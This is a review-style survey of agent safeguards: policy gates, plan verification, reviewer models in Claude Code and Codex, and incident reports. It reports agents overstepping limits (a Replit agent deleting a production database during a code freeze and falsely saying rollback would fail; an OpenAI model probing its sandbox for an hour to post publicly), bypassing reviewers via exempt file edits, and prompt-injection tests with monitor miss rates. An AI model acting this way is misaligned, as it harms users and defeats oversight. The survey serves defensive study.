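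Unlike Reddy's gates, LeanGuard did not raise success, probably because there were few violations to prevent. The 33 forbidden calls in the first row of violations occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%), so preventing them could not have improved the average much. The true number may be higher, because a replay cannot check whether customers had confirmed. Most of the loss was in retail, where the tools already refuse many bad calls and success fell by 7.9 points even with hints. Some of the blocks there came from a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's rule.

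### Correcting the call by proof

Some refused calls would be allowed with a different argument. LeanGuard can search a fixed list of small edits for one that makes the call provably comply with the policy. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller sum.

Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 policy refusals, 252 of which were due to an argument's value. The search found a permitted edit for 88 of those 252, usually in about 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the edit redirected a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

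The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment does not show that they would help. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same correction anyway, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an agent that can find the right correction is probably also better at the rest of the task. The proof covers only whether the policy admits the new call. A customer who wanted to pay with a certificate may not want the agent to charge a card, so a repaired call would still need the usual confirmation.

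### Verifying a plan before the first call

A hint comes after the agent has gone wrong, and by then the agent may have taken a step it cannot undo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before acting. The plan is a small program whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on their results. For example, a cancellation plan might look up the booking, compute how many hours ago the customer made it, and cancel or decline.

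An automated verifier, Dafny, checks every path through the plan for three things:

- Each call meets the tool's stated preconditions.
- The plan never reaches a step from which it cannot continue.
- No path breaks a policy rule.

The cancellation plan above would fail because it doesn't check whether the customer has flown a segment. When a plan fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. It can also build plans from verified parts for standard procedures such as refunds. With these parts, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

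The agent then works through the plan, but it can deviate, so a monitor still checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan. Verifying the plan in advance can also cover duties that a gate cannot enforce, such as reading back a file after writing it, because the verifier rejects a plan that omits the step. The agent may still abandon the plan before reaching that step.

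He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guards: AgentSpec's coded rules, a model that judges each call, and a monitor based on behavioural contracts. AgentSpec was the best of the three on the airline tasks. The table gives the share of these tasks that each agent completed without a violation.

| Model | No guard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% |
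| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% |

Soteria had no violations in any setting. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in any of these experiments, had 11 violations over the 50 tasks, so capable models from early 2026 still needed a check.

Much of the gain had little to do with preventing violations. Even when violations are not counted as failures, unguarded Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, and Soteria raised this to 90.4%. In 23 retail tasks that required a database change, the unguarded agent collected the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when.

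He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, and 12 with a verified plan built from standard parts. Violations fell to zero only after they added the monitor. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the planning adds.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the table's figures come from one run per task. In a five-run repeat with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raises its cost. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost about 12.5 cents instead of 3. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks that need only one plan each, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded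 agent for all four models.

### Advice, and calls the model cannot write

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines refusals with advice about what to do next. One example is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only with an urgent reason and proof that no economy seat is available. Unguarded agents often invented the urgent reason or never booked anything.

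A loop of language models translates the manual into formal rules, and a program compiles these into a game between the agent and its environment. Much like Gu and Zhu's method, MENTOR works out in advance which calls would leave no way to finish without breaking the rules. It also marks the calls that make progress. MENTOR uses these results in two ways.

The *prompt shield* blocks an unsafe call and returns the rule that the call broke, with a suggested next call, such as checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago. It also blocks the agent from finishing while a booking is still due, up to a set number of calls.

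The *token shield* acts while the model is writing. It sets a token's probability to zero if that token could lead only to forbidden tool names, and it raises the probability of tokens that continue a useful call. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which operators have with open models but often not with commercial ones. Because the shield constrains each argument separately, the model can still write a forbidden combination of arguments, so MENTOR checks the finished call again.

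Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed compliantly in all five of its runs. On tasks adapted from τ²-bench's airline domain, the prompt shield raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On adapted retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 23% to 26% for Haiku. Each domain had only about 50 tasks, so Haiku's gains could be due to chance.

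Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on open models. In one set of operations tasks, an unguarded Gemma 4 agent scored 51%. AgentSpec raised this to 62% and MENTOR's prompt shield to 72%. Progent, which limits an agent's privileges, scored 47%, and DynaGuard, a specialised reviewer model, scored 28%. The researchers found that agents under the other guards often repeated blocked calls because they received no guidance on how to proceed.

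Masking tokens was meant to help weak models that don't follow advice, but the results are mixed. On some tasks, the token shield helped Llama 3.1, a small open model from 2024, but the prompt shield did not. On banking tasks, Llama went from 0% to 43% with the token shield and 76% with the prompt shield.

MENTOR's verdicts are less deterministic than they look, because a language model converts the task description and free-text tool results into the facts that the rules use. If the model misreads an ordinary trip as urgent, the shield will allow business class whenever no economy seat is available. The adapted tasks leave out the conversation with a customer, which Anand and colleagues say their method cannot handle, so their airline results are not comparable with those from the other experiments.

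### Zero violations and zero harm

LeanGuard and Soteria both report zero violations. This result follows from their design, because a monitor refuses every call that breaks a rule and the researchers then count breaches of the same rules. Any violation would have indicated a bug in the monitor. The count doesn't show whether rules are missing or misstate the policy. He and colleagues, for example, corrected some of their rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

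One airline case from He and colleagues shows that a violation need not cause harm. An unguarded agent upgraded a ticket to business class, which made it cancellable, and then cancelled it. They count a violation because the agent never called the tool that checks for flown segments, and they also consider the upgrade an improper workaround. But the final database matched the benchmark's answer, so the benchmark's own solution probably includes the upgrade. Cancellation was also the expected outcome, so skipping the check probably did no harm.

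Sankar and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for violations outside their formal rules. The judge compared each run with the full written policy and flagged 9.7% of runs without a gate and 6.5% under LeanGuard with hints. In 18 cases, it wrongly flagged a roaming activation that the rules allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements missing from the formal policy. In some flagged runs, LeanGuard had relied on a confirmation that the customer had not really given, because a model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes. The proof covers how LeanGuard handles a confirmation but doesn't guarantee that the customer gave it.

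A gate can also eliminate violations by refusing useful work. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard in a read-only configuration. Direct attacks, in which someone gives harmful instructions straight to the agent, succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In finance, travel and legal work, no direct attacks succeeded, but the agents completed no legitimate tasks either. The telecom results are more informative, because legitimate tasks there rarely needed a write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

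Attacks still succeeded in 289 of the guarded DTap runs, although LeanGuard admitted no state-changing calls in those runs. The agent caused harm through what it said to people, by misreporting a bill, asking for passport details under a false pretext or inventing a company policy. In the medical tasks, some types of attack still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time, including those that aimed to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore a patient's allergies.

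## Deployed systems: reviewer models and human approval

Coding agents run shell commands on real machines, and a person usually had to approve each risky command before it ran. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now send most of those decisions to a reviewer model. Both companies made the change after finding that many users approve nearly everything or turn off the permission prompts.

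### The habit of approving

A permission prompt shows a proposed command and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse some requests, although a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

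Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule allowing a whole interpreter, such as every command that starts with `python`. The two kinds of rule are almost equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had also allowed every command that starts with `python`.

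Approval prompts can fail even when people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). People filed these reports after something went wrong, so the reports don't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

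Users may also switch from approving each action to interrupting the agent. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it usually comes too late to stop a single command that deletes a database.

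### A test with planted commands

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer, on the same commands.

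The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only auto mode stopped a command, so we can calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could refuse it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so this difference could come from a few of them.

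Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap, so testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed in other ways, such as approving prompts faster from the start.

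The setting probably made people look worse at this than they would be in their own work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and their job was to finish the coding task. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often resemble reasonable steps. Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no false-block rate for the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that a reviewer model is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

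People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They answered only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

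In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that escalating a decision to a person helps only if the person has a reason to refuse.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked just 39.6%. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions to a prompt that they usually approved.

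### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August the company began making it the default, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Each proposed action goes through up to five steps:

1. **The user's rules.** Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. When auto mode starts, it suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, such as the one for `python`.
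2. **Exempt actions.** Most file reads and edits inside the project directory run without review. Edits to protected files are an exception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies the exemption for edits by noting that people can check them later through version control.
3. **The first stage.** Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The model answers with one token, yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs.
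4. **The second stage.** If the first stage flags the action, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before it decides. Only the last instruction changes, so the server can reuse most of its earlier computation.
5. **The refusal.** If the second stage also decides to block, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way instead of getting around the block.

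The reviewer checks each action against more than twenty default rules, a short list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and tried to delete them. The reviewer should block the deletion because it is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In a real case at Anthropic, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

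The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the agent's text because the agent might argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. It withholds tool results because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

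Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. When the reviewer also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real mistakes. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Even with the chosen combination, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up.

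Claude Code now supplies some of the missing facts itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and gives the reviewer the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. These facts come from the harness, so the agent cannot misreport them.

Delegation creates another gap. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the sub-agent does could look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts and each action while it works. It also reviews the finished work, but can then only attach a warning to the sub-agent's report.

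### When auto mode keeps refusing

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Sah's verifier, described earlier, instead let the third rejected proposal through. But Claude Code's fallback depends on users, who approve 97% of prompts. They may look more closely at a prompt that follows several refusals, though Anthropic has not published figures on this.

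In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocked actions, since there was no one to ask for approval. According to the current documentation, the agent now continues, though the blocked action still does not run. This lets a long job continue after a few false blocks, but it also gives an agent that keeps proposing violations more chances to find one the reviewer misses.

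The check is fail-closed, meaning that Claude Code refuses the action if the reviewer gives no verdict, for example because its reply is unreadable. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It finds these limits by rereading the transcript for each action, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule where the user needs a firm guarantee.

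### The March error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user has authorised.

| | Real calls | Overeager actions | Synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% false blocks | 6.6% misses | 1.8% misses |
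| Both stages | 0.4% false blocks | 17% misses | 5.7% misses |
| Share of first-stage flags that the second stage clears | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The second stage raises the miss rate because it considers only flagged actions, and all it can do is confirm a flag or clear it. A violation gets through if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage flags it and the second clears it. If *m* is the first stage's miss rate and *c* is the share of correct flags that the second stage clears, then:

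total miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934*c*, where *c* is the share of correct alarms that the second stage removes, so *c* is about 0.11. The second stage therefore removes 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones. A call is refused only if both stages flag it, rather than if either does.

Anthropic accepts the extra misses because the first stage alone would interrupt too much. If 8.5% of harmless calls were wrongly blocked, a session would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless calls. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

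In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but incorrectly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, about 9 of which were misses. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 leaks, the same method gives an interval of 4% to 7%.

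The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the 52 cases, which came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and those might also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

### Newer measurements

No larger set of real overeager actions appears to have replaced the 52. In August 2026, Anthropic reported two newer miss rates on other material. One is the 11% for the planted commands. The other is for synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into recordings of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and 7% afterward. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer with more information caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed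 about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The highest miss rates come from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine work on servers and deployments. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which targets the agent should touch or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a correct answer fixed in advance.

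| Test | Tester | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions that reached the reviewer | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic and a research vendor | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |

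Ji and colleagues stress that their requests differ from ordinary traffic, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's. Among the actions it reviewed in their test, auto mode blocked 29.7% of those that exceeded the user's authority and 31.9% of those that did not, so its verdicts did not help identify which actions to refuse. The test took place by early April, shortly after the release, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since.

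The overall miss rate was higher because 36.8% of the actions never reached the reviewer. These were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode exempts from review. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the file where the tool stored its records. In clean-up tasks, where this was most common, 92.9% of the violations got through. This is a failure of complete mediation, because agents could achieve the same effect by an exempt route as by a reviewed one.

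Auto mode's reviewer also has to judge shell commands whose text may not show their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which may delete only old build files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a file in the project.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs each command first in a copy of the workspace with no network access, much as Tether does. A reviewer model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They compared Caper with six existing systems on tasks in which a project's own tools secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks under Caper and in at least 35.3% under each of the others. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools.

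Auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues replaced its reviewer with an OpenAI model and ran each task once, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product as Anthropic ships it. They also built the hidden-deletion benchmark themselves. Caper can only undo changes inside the copy, so it would have to block a payment or an email until the reviewer approved it.

### Prompt injection and the reviewer's share of the credit

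Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with no reviewer and no approval prompts, the average success rate against the same models was still only 0.09%, which would be 2 of 2,160 attempts if each model faced 720. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

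Ten repeats of one scenario are also weaker evidence than ten different scenarios. Even with zero successes in 72, up to about 4% of new scenarios drawn from the same source could work. The attackers had optimised their scenarios against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so a determined attacker who targeted the newer models might do better.

The test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. The reviewer, together with the sandbox it guards, apparently stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic paid for the test, which used a custom browser connection without the safeguards that either company builds into its own. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

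### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, judges fewer actions. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The agent can read files, edit the current project and run local commands, but it cannot write elsewhere or use the network. If an action needs more access, the agent must request approval. These requests used to go to the user, but with Auto-review on, they go to a second Codex agent used only to rule on them.

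OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes replacing human approval with a reviewer model as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer can allow a single action outside the sandbox, such as a download from a particular site. It cannot grant general network access, add a directory to those the agent may edit, or unprotect a protected file. It also approves or denies visits to new websites and some calls to outside tools.

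The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical ones. If the reviewer crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the action does not run.

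After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask. The turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one more attempt at that exact action. The reviewer also checks that attempt and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

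- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 asked to leave it, and each would previously have interrupted a person.
- The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7.
- After 4 of the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer way. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Human stops fell from 720 to 3, a 240-fold reduction, compared with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200-fold. In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved. The other 0.9% is a rough estimate of the false-block rate, and it is probably too high because users may have approved some dangerous requests.

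Neither figure measures safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would do better on both. OpenAI tested safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious. In MonitoringBench, a set of harmful runs, the reviewer refused at least one action in 96.1% of runs. A run counts as caught even if the refusal came after a harmful step, so this result does not give the miss rate per action.

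OpenAI has not published a miss rate for real dangerous requests like the one Anthropic calculated from its 52 cases. It says Auto-review offers no deterministic guarantee and its own red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Outside testers have also got harmful actions past both companies' reviewers. OpenAI warns that Auto-review would not stop a model that hid its intentions, because it could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

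### What each reviewer has authority over

Both reviewers can allow or refuse an action, but neither can substitute another. Fixed code in the harness counts the refusals and determines when to involve a person or stop. The two reviewers differ mainly in what still protects the user when the reviewer makes a mistake.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox and tool calls that need approval |
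| Actions it does not review | Most reads, edits in the project, anything a narrow rule allows | Everything the sandbox or the rules already permit |
| Protection after a wrong approval | Deny rules, and a sandbox if the user has turned one on | The sandbox still confines the agent's other actions |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Tool results | Withheld | Included |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user, or carries on without the action if nobody is there | Ends the turn |

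In Codex, the operating system enforces the boundary for every action, and the reviewer decides only on exceptions. In Claude Code's auto mode without a sandbox, the reviewer's judgement is the boundary for most shell commands, so a harmful command that it wrongly approves can reach anything the user's account can reach. Claude Code can also run a sandbox alongside auto mode. The agent then lists the network hosts that a command needs, and if the reviewer approves, only that command can reach those hosts. This is close to how Auto-review works.

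A sandbox also reduces the number of decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled 93% of the actions without involving the reviewer. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because every new capability needs configuration. OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox slightly for routine work rather than teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly.

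Neither design reviews actions in the exempt area, even harmful ones. For example, an agent in Codex's sandbox can overwrite a day's uncommitted work without review, because it has permission to edit the project. Codex makes the project's `.git` directory read-only by default, so committed work should survive.

The two companies also disagree about whether a reviewer should read tool results. OpenAI's reviewer reads them, so it can check where the agent found a job number, but an attacker who controls a result can try to influence the verdict. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see tool results, which protects it from this attack but means it may have to guess where the job number came from. Anthropic's tests favour withholding tool results, but they used its own model on its own cases, and neither company has published a direct comparison of the designs.

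Outsiders can study Auto-review more easily than auto mode because OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and policy, while Anthropic has not released auto mode's source. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, could therefore test auto mode only from within Claude Code. When the user's message contained the instruction for a call, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is consistent with a reviewer that treats the user's words as consent. Since August, Anthropic has described a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them.

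### When agent and reviewer make the same mistake

In both products, the reviewer usually comes from the same company as the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 is the default reviewer for Claude Code. If it is unavailable, the session's model is usually used instead, so the agent and the reviewer may be the same model with different instructions. In April, OpenAI's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning.

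Using the same model family for the agent and the reviewer matters if it makes both misread the same request. For example, if the agent takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite history, and similar training leads the reviewer to the same interpretation, the reviewer will approve. Withholding the agent's explanation prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake. Earlier studies of language-model judges found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but they did not cover permission decisions.

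Most of the published miss rates would not reveal this problem, because the cases tested did not begin with an error by the agent. People or test software wrote the planted commands, the synthetic leaks and Apollo's attacks. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions did begin with an agent's error, and the miss rate for them (17%) was higher than for the planted commands (11%) or the leaks (5.7%).

Shared errors could explain this, but overeager actions could also be harder to judge. They look like a normal part of the task, while uploading passwords to a strange website looks wrong in almost any context. OpenAI's reviewer also did worse on overeager actions than on its narrower set of injections, although both sets were synthetic. This suggests that ambiguity explains at least part of the difference.

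Neither company reports how often its reviewer approves mistakes by a related model compared with an unrelated one. An experiment could collect harmful actions that several companies' agents proposed by mistake and have each company's reviewer model judge all of them. If every reviewer missed more errors from its own model family, operators would have a good reason to use an agent and a reviewer from different companies. Claude Code now lets users choose the reviewer's model, but the documented setting offers no obvious way to select another company's.

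### What the logs can show

Anthropic and OpenAI can both count approvals, refusals and interruptions precisely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A normal security log records that a program opened a network connection. The Codex logs that OpenAI (2026) describes also include the user's request, the approval decision and the tool's result, so an investigator can work out why the agent opened the connection. Another model reads these logs first and passes its analysis to OpenAI's security team.

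How much harm the reviewer prevented is much harder to determine from a log. Gusto, one of the three customers, found at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False blocks alone could produce that figure if Gusto's sessions had about 26 harmless calls each. At the March false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of that length has a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶).

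A missed violation is even harder to find, because it appears in the log as an ordinary approval. The miss rate matters because even rare misses add up over a long run, but estimating it requires checking a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. If one action in 1,000 were a violation and the reviewer missed 10% of them, a person would have to read about 10,000 allowed actions, on average, to find one miss. This may be why the published rates come mostly from planted or synthetic cases.

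Anthropic tried to measure harm more directly. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and rate the worst thing the agent did in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is consistent with the planted-command result, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if the reviewer had prevented nothing.

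The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests. Developers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive. Anthropic could have avoided this by assigning the new default to a random half of accounts for a few weeks and comparing the two halves.

Some customers still review the riskiest work themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks every call by hand. At Nuro, a self-driving company, engineers block the most dangerous commands with deny rules and leave the rest to the reviewer model. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A person who reads ten important prompts a day is much better able to catch a dangerous one than the testers who had already answered 50 when it appeared.

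## Incident reports: where the checks failed

Since July 2025, agents have deleted a live database, published work against instructions and broken into other companies' systems. In most of these cases, people had already set a limit, and the incident reports show what it depended on.

### A code freeze in the chat window

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and repeated the instruction several times. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin described the episode in public posts as it unfolded.

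The freeze existed only as messages in the model's context. No gate checked the agent's commands against it, and the agent worked on the live application's database, so the harness ran the command like any other. A freeze is among the easiest rules for a gate to enforce, because the gate only has to store whether the freeze is on and refuse every write while it is.

Lemkin found the loss himself, soon after it happened. The agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. A user who believed the agent might have given up. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation protects even users who never think about the risk because, unlike the planning mode,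 it does not have to be switched on.

### Why a sequence can show what a single action does not

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and first released to a limited group of its staff. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the contest's instructions, which call for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked external access, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its results on GitHub.

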